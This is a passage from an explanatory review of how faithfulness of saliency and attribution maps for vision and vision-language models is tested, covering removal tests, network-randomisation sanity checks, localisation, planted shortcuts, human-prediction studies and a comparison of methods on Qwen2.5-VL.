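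ROAR also takes a lot of compute. Testing six methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs for each combination, takes 90 runs, not counting the random removals. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests but note that researchers have applied it only at small scale. It is hardly practical for a vision-language model with billions of parameters. ROAR also gives an average for a whole dataset, so it can't show whether the map for one answer is right.

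### When a method optimises its own test

EAGLE's search directly maximises what the insertion and deletion tests measure, and the search by Gu and colleagues does the same for insertion. Such methods can do well on these tests because they optimise for them. Gu and colleagues consider it an advantage that such a search "directly optimizes quantities aligned with faithfulness".

That argument is fair if the aim is to find a small region sufficient for the answer, because the test measures exactly that. It is much weaker evidence that the search is better than a gradient method at finding what the model used in the unaltered photograph.

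The search can also rank a region highly because of the filler that replaces it. Suppose that painting one patch of wall black creates a square that the model mistakes for an open window, which makes "glass" less likely. A search that uses black filler will rank that patch highly, and a deletion test with the same filler will give the ranking a good score. A fairer test would use a different filler or regions of a different shape. VTRACE has a milder form of this problem, because it uses the effect of removing inputs only to set the balance between image and text.

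Training a model to produce good maps leads to the same problem. In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL when its saliency maps fell inside boxes people had drawn around the relevant region. On test images from the same collection, the share of the map inside the box was 30.1%, compared with 25.3% after similar training without this reward and 19.3% for the original model. But once a model has been rewarded for this overlap, the overlap is no longer independent evidence that it uses the right part of the image.

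### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that require neither removing parts of the input nor drawing bounding boxes. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the network has learned something else or nothing at all. The first test replaces the trained weights with random numbers and compares the maps from before and after. Its cascading version randomizes the weights layer by layer, from the output towards the input. The second test trains the same architecture on a copy of the dataset with shuffled labels and compares the resulting maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

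Guided Backprop, a pixel-gradient method that drops negative values during the backward pass, barely reacted to either change, and its variants, including Guided Grad-CAM, behaved the same way. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, their maps were also the most similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses neither the model nor its training data. Such maps look convincing because they trace the edges of objects.

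Gradient times input is a disputed case. Sarpong and Commey record it as passing both tests, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that the outline of a bird stayed visible in its maps however many layers were random. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found the same for the outline of a handwritten 3 in the test with shuffled labels, and for a bird in maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. Gradient times input keeps such outlines because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. If black pixels are stored as 0, the background around the digit scores 0 whatever the weights are, so some trace of the digit appears in the map of any network.

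*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test itself has confounders, so two maps can be similar for reasons unrelated to the method. In a photograph of one object against a plain background, even a random network may respond mostly to the object, and a faithful method would then give similar maps before and after randomization. On tasks designed to avoid such confounding, Guided Backprop did as well as the plain gradient. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes these tasks as combining several objects, or parts of objects, in one image.

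The choice of similarity measure matters too. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, a common measure of image similarity, citing a finding by Binder and colleagues that such scores can stay misleadingly high because some structure from the input survives when the later layers are randomized.

Cosine similarity can also stay high when randomisation changes the order of a map's scores, if all the scores are positive. If three patches score 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 before randomisation and 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 after it, their order has reversed, but the cosine similarity is still 0.99.

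*qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared attribution maps from a vision transformer before and after full randomisation. Integrated Gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 between the old and new maps. The model's built-in map kept a similarity of 0.963, which alone would suggest failure, but the rank correlation between its old and new patch scores was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by 10.9%, about what one would expect by chance. RISE, which masks the image at random, and a gradient-weighted version of rollout both had similarities close to 1, though their rankings also got worse. Because of this, *qZACH-ViT* treats their good results on deletion-type tests with caution.

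Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is correct. A program that seeded a random-number generator with the network's weights and drew the resulting noise as a map would pass, because any change to the weights would change the map. The test can identify methods that largely ignore the network, but it can't rank the remaining methods.

### Agreement with regions people marked

A localisation test compares a map with a box or outline that people drew around an object. In one such test, the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-valued point lies inside the box or outline. This rewards a plausible map even if the model used something else. If the table is outlined but LXMERT got "glass" from the bottle, a map that points to the table scores a hit, while a faithful map misses because it points to the bottle.

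Guided Backprop shows this problem in practice. In Zimmermann and Loho's pointing game it scored 0.887 at the better of two layers, well above Integrated Gradients, even though its attributions had barely changed under randomisation in the earlier tests. A random ranking scored 0.458, presumably because the objects fill a large part of many images, so a hit rate of 50% may be little better than chance.

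In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) used localisation to test whether larger models have better attribution maps. They tested 11 image classifiers with 7 million to 303 million parameters, including two vision transformers, and ran each experiment with three random seeds. The images were chest X-rays with signs of COVID-19, chest X-rays with a collapsed lung, and photographs of pets, all with the relevant area outlined. They made the maps with five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM.

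In most comparisons, deeper and larger models did not score better, and smaller ones often matched or beat them. Pretraining usually raised accuracy and made the maps depend more on the learned weights, but it didn't consistently improve localisation. In some cases, a very accurate model had a localisation precision close to zero.

Such a case could mean that the model got its answers from outside the marked area, which would be a serious problem in a medical system. It could also mean that the attribution method failed to find the area the model used. When the marked area is small, a low score may reflect the method's resolution more than the model's behavior. The outlines of collapsed lungs, for example, covered only 1.4% of the image on average, or 709 pixels. One of the five methods scored square patches of 256 pixels each, so an average outline was smaller than three of its patches.

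One of the two measures Cedro and Chlebus used also counts negative scores, and treats them as correct only if they lie outside the object's outline. This assumes that every part of the object supports the answer. But part of an object can count against the right answer, and the background can support it, so a faithful map could score lower on this measure.

### Models with known answers

One can know the true contributions by building the task oneself, as Lyu and colleagues did when they tested DIME on sums and products of random numbers. This works well for checking a calculation, but a small network trained on random numbers has little in common with a vision-language model.

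Sarpong and Commey describe a more realistic approach by Bastings and colleagues, who planted shortcuts in text classifiers. They added certain words to the training data that revealed the label, checked that the trained model relied on them, and then tested whether attribution methods ranked those words near the top.

The same could be done with images by adding a small blue square to every training photograph whose answer is "glass", then showing the trained model a photograph of a wooden table with and without the square. If the model answers "glass" with the square and "wood" without it, the square must be responsible for the change, and a faithful map should highlight it. A localisation test would penalise that map for missing the table.

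Testing an attribution method on a model with a planted shortcut seems to give the strongest evidence available for a trained model, because it compares the attribution with what the model has been shown to use rather than with what people expect it to use. The main limitation is that a planted shortcut is usually a single, compact cue. A method that finds a blue square may still do badly when the answer depends on several objects and on how the question describes them. The test therefore has to resemble the kind of error one is looking for.

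### Can people predict the model from its explanations?

The results mentioned earlier for people who predicted LXMERT's answers from MultiViz displays came from a larger experiment, whose displays went well beyond attribution maps. Liang and colleagues divided 15 people into five groups of three, and each group saw one more kind of information than the last. Everyone had to predict the model's output for 20 cases per task. The average accuracies were:

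| What people saw | LXMERT, questions about photographs | Film genres | Sentiment in videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance within each modality | 55.0% | 50.0% | 71.7% |
| + interactions between modalities | 65.0% | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| + the same maps for the most active neurons | 61.7% | 56.7% | 78.3% |
| + other inputs that activate those neurons | 71.7% | 61.7% | 100% |
| + each neuron's weight in the prediction | 81.7% | 65.0% | 100% |

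For LXMERT, agreement between the three people also rose, from 0.39 with the simplest display to 0.86 with the full one. A larger test of the full display, with 100 questions, gave 80% accuracy, so the result doesn't seem to be a fluke of the 20 questions.

Most of the improvement for LXMERT appeared in the last two rows, which add similar examples and prediction weights. The first three rows, which contain the attribution maps, differ by only a few answers. Of two further groups who saw only part of the display, the one shown the examples and the weights was right 71.7% of the time, and the one shown the neurons' maps and the weights was right 51.7% of the time. The study is therefore reasonable evidence for MultiViz as a whole but weak evidence for the maps.

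The study also lacked a control group that saw no explanation. LXMERT answers about 72.5% of VQA questions correctly, so if the 20 questions were typical, a person who saw the photograph and answered each question correctly would have predicted the model's answers about as well as the fourth group did. Without that control group, it is hard to tell how much the first four displays helped.

Liang and colleagues included a control group in another experiment, in which people sorted a model's errors into three types: failures to perceive the input, to connect the modalities, or to draw the right conclusion. Five people saw MultiViz and five saw no visualisation. For LXMERT, agreement within the group was 0.60 with MultiViz, compared with 0.14 without it, and confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 was 4.21, compared with 2.15. For a different model, tested on computer-generated pictures, agreement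 was 0.67 with MultiViz and 0.05 without it. But nobody knew the correct type of each error, so the groups with MultiViz may have agreed on the wrong type.

Asking people to rate maps is even less informative. Gong and colleagues had 12 volunteers score the maps for 10 questions from 1 to 5. The average was 3.6 for the original model and 4.5 for the one they had trained. The criteria included visual coherence and relevance to the question, so the ratings mostly measure how plausible the maps look.

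### Seven methods on one model

Gong and colleagues also ran one of the few side-by-side comparisons on a current kind of vision-language model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They tested their own method, which they designed to be fast enough to use during training. For each image patch, the method adds up the patch's direct contributions to a word's logit across all attention heads and drops negative totals. It ignores indirect routes through other tokens, and they concede that it may not be the most faithful method.

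They used 1,000 images from each of three datasets, COCO Caption, OpenPSG and GranDf, and measured the average log-likelihood of the model's original response. On their scale, 100 is the value with the full image and 0 is the value with a blank one. These are the deletion scores after removing the top 5% and 30% of pixels, where lower is better:

| Method | COCO, 5% | COCO, 30% | OpenPSG, 5% | OpenPSG, 30% | GranDf, 5% | GranDf, 30% |
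|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 84.4 | 73.5 | 85.1 | 68.7 | 79.7 | 66.6 |
| Rollout | 84.8 | 58.5 | 87.8 | 59.3 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.2 | 78.3 | 87.3 | 76.6 | 81.7 | 74.1 |
| AttnLRP | 76.4 | 52.9 | 84.6 | 58.5 | 71.0 | 44.6 |
| Token Activation Map | 83.9 | 73.3 | 82.9 | 69.8 | 78.4 | 66.9 |
| Gong and colleagues | 71.0 | 50.3 | 71.5 | 49.1 | 68.9 | 49.2 |

The insertion scores, where higher is better, were:

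| Method | COCO, 5% | COCO, 30% | OpenPSG, 5% | OpenPSG, 30% | GranDf, 5% | GranDf, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.1 | 16.0 | −7.1 | 10.6 | −5.6 | 15.9 |
| Rollout | −0.1 | 38.4 | −8.4 | 24.4 | −4.9 | 26.0 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.1 | 28.0 | −7.1 | 16.1 | −4.8 | 23.0 |
| AttnLRP | −0.1 | 45.7 | −11.8 | 39.7 | −13.5 | 30.4 |
| Token Activation Map | 0.0 | 45.2 | −3.7 | 30.9 | 4.0 | 36.9 |
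| Gong and colleagues | 0.1 | 45.2 | −2.7 | 35.9 | −0.6 | 36.6 |

The seventh method, CAM, had the same scores as Grad-CAM, so the experiment effectively compares six methods. The experiment did not include a random ranking, so we can't tell whether the weakest methods did better than chance.

Gong and colleagues' method scored best on deletion in every column except the last, where AttnLRP scored best. For insertion at 30%, AttnLRP scored best on COCO and OpenPSG, and Token Activation Map scored best on GranDf. Raw attention did poorly on both tests and had the lowest insertion score at 30% on all three datasets.

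The ranking also depends on how much of the image one removes. Rollout had the worst deletion score on OpenPSG and GranDf with 5% of the image removed, but the third best on all three datasets with 30% removed. It seems bad at picking out the few most important pixels but fairly good at finding the broader area that matters.

On COCO, Token Activation Map was no better than raw attention at deletion (73.3 against 73.5) but far better at insertion (45.2 against 16.0). This could happen if the regions it finds are sufficient for much of the response but the rest of the photograph contains similar evidence. In that case, the two tests measure different things, and averaging their scores would hide the difference.

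On OpenPSG, restoring the top 5% of pixels to a blank canvas gave every method a negative score, meaning that the response was less likely than with the canvas left blank. AttnLRP scored worst at 5% and best at 30%. Its top pixels are unlikely to have counted against the response. A few fragments on a blank background make a strange image, which probably misleads the model more than an empty one does.

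### How often methods disagree

Tests often give contradictory results outside this experiment too. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method that ranked highest on one measure of faithfulness often ranked lowest on another.

The attributions themselves also differ between methods. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction, so at least half of the comparisons fell below 0.5. For five regions, a correlation of 0.5 could mean that one method ranks them A, B, C, D, E and the other ranks them C, B, A, E, D, so that the two disagree about which region matters most and which matters least.

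Even a single method can give conflicting attributions when its settings change. Sarpong and Commey cite another finding, by Sturmfels and colleagues, that changing the reference in Integrated Gradients from zeros to an average input can reverse the signs of most feature attributions for the same input.

Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods answer different questions, as gradients and Integrated Gradients do when two pieces of evidence are redundant. Agreement doesn't prove that an attribution is right, since closely related methods can share the same fault. In Gong and colleagues' comparison, CAM and Grad-CAM agreed perfectly but had the worst deletion scores after 30% on all three datasets.
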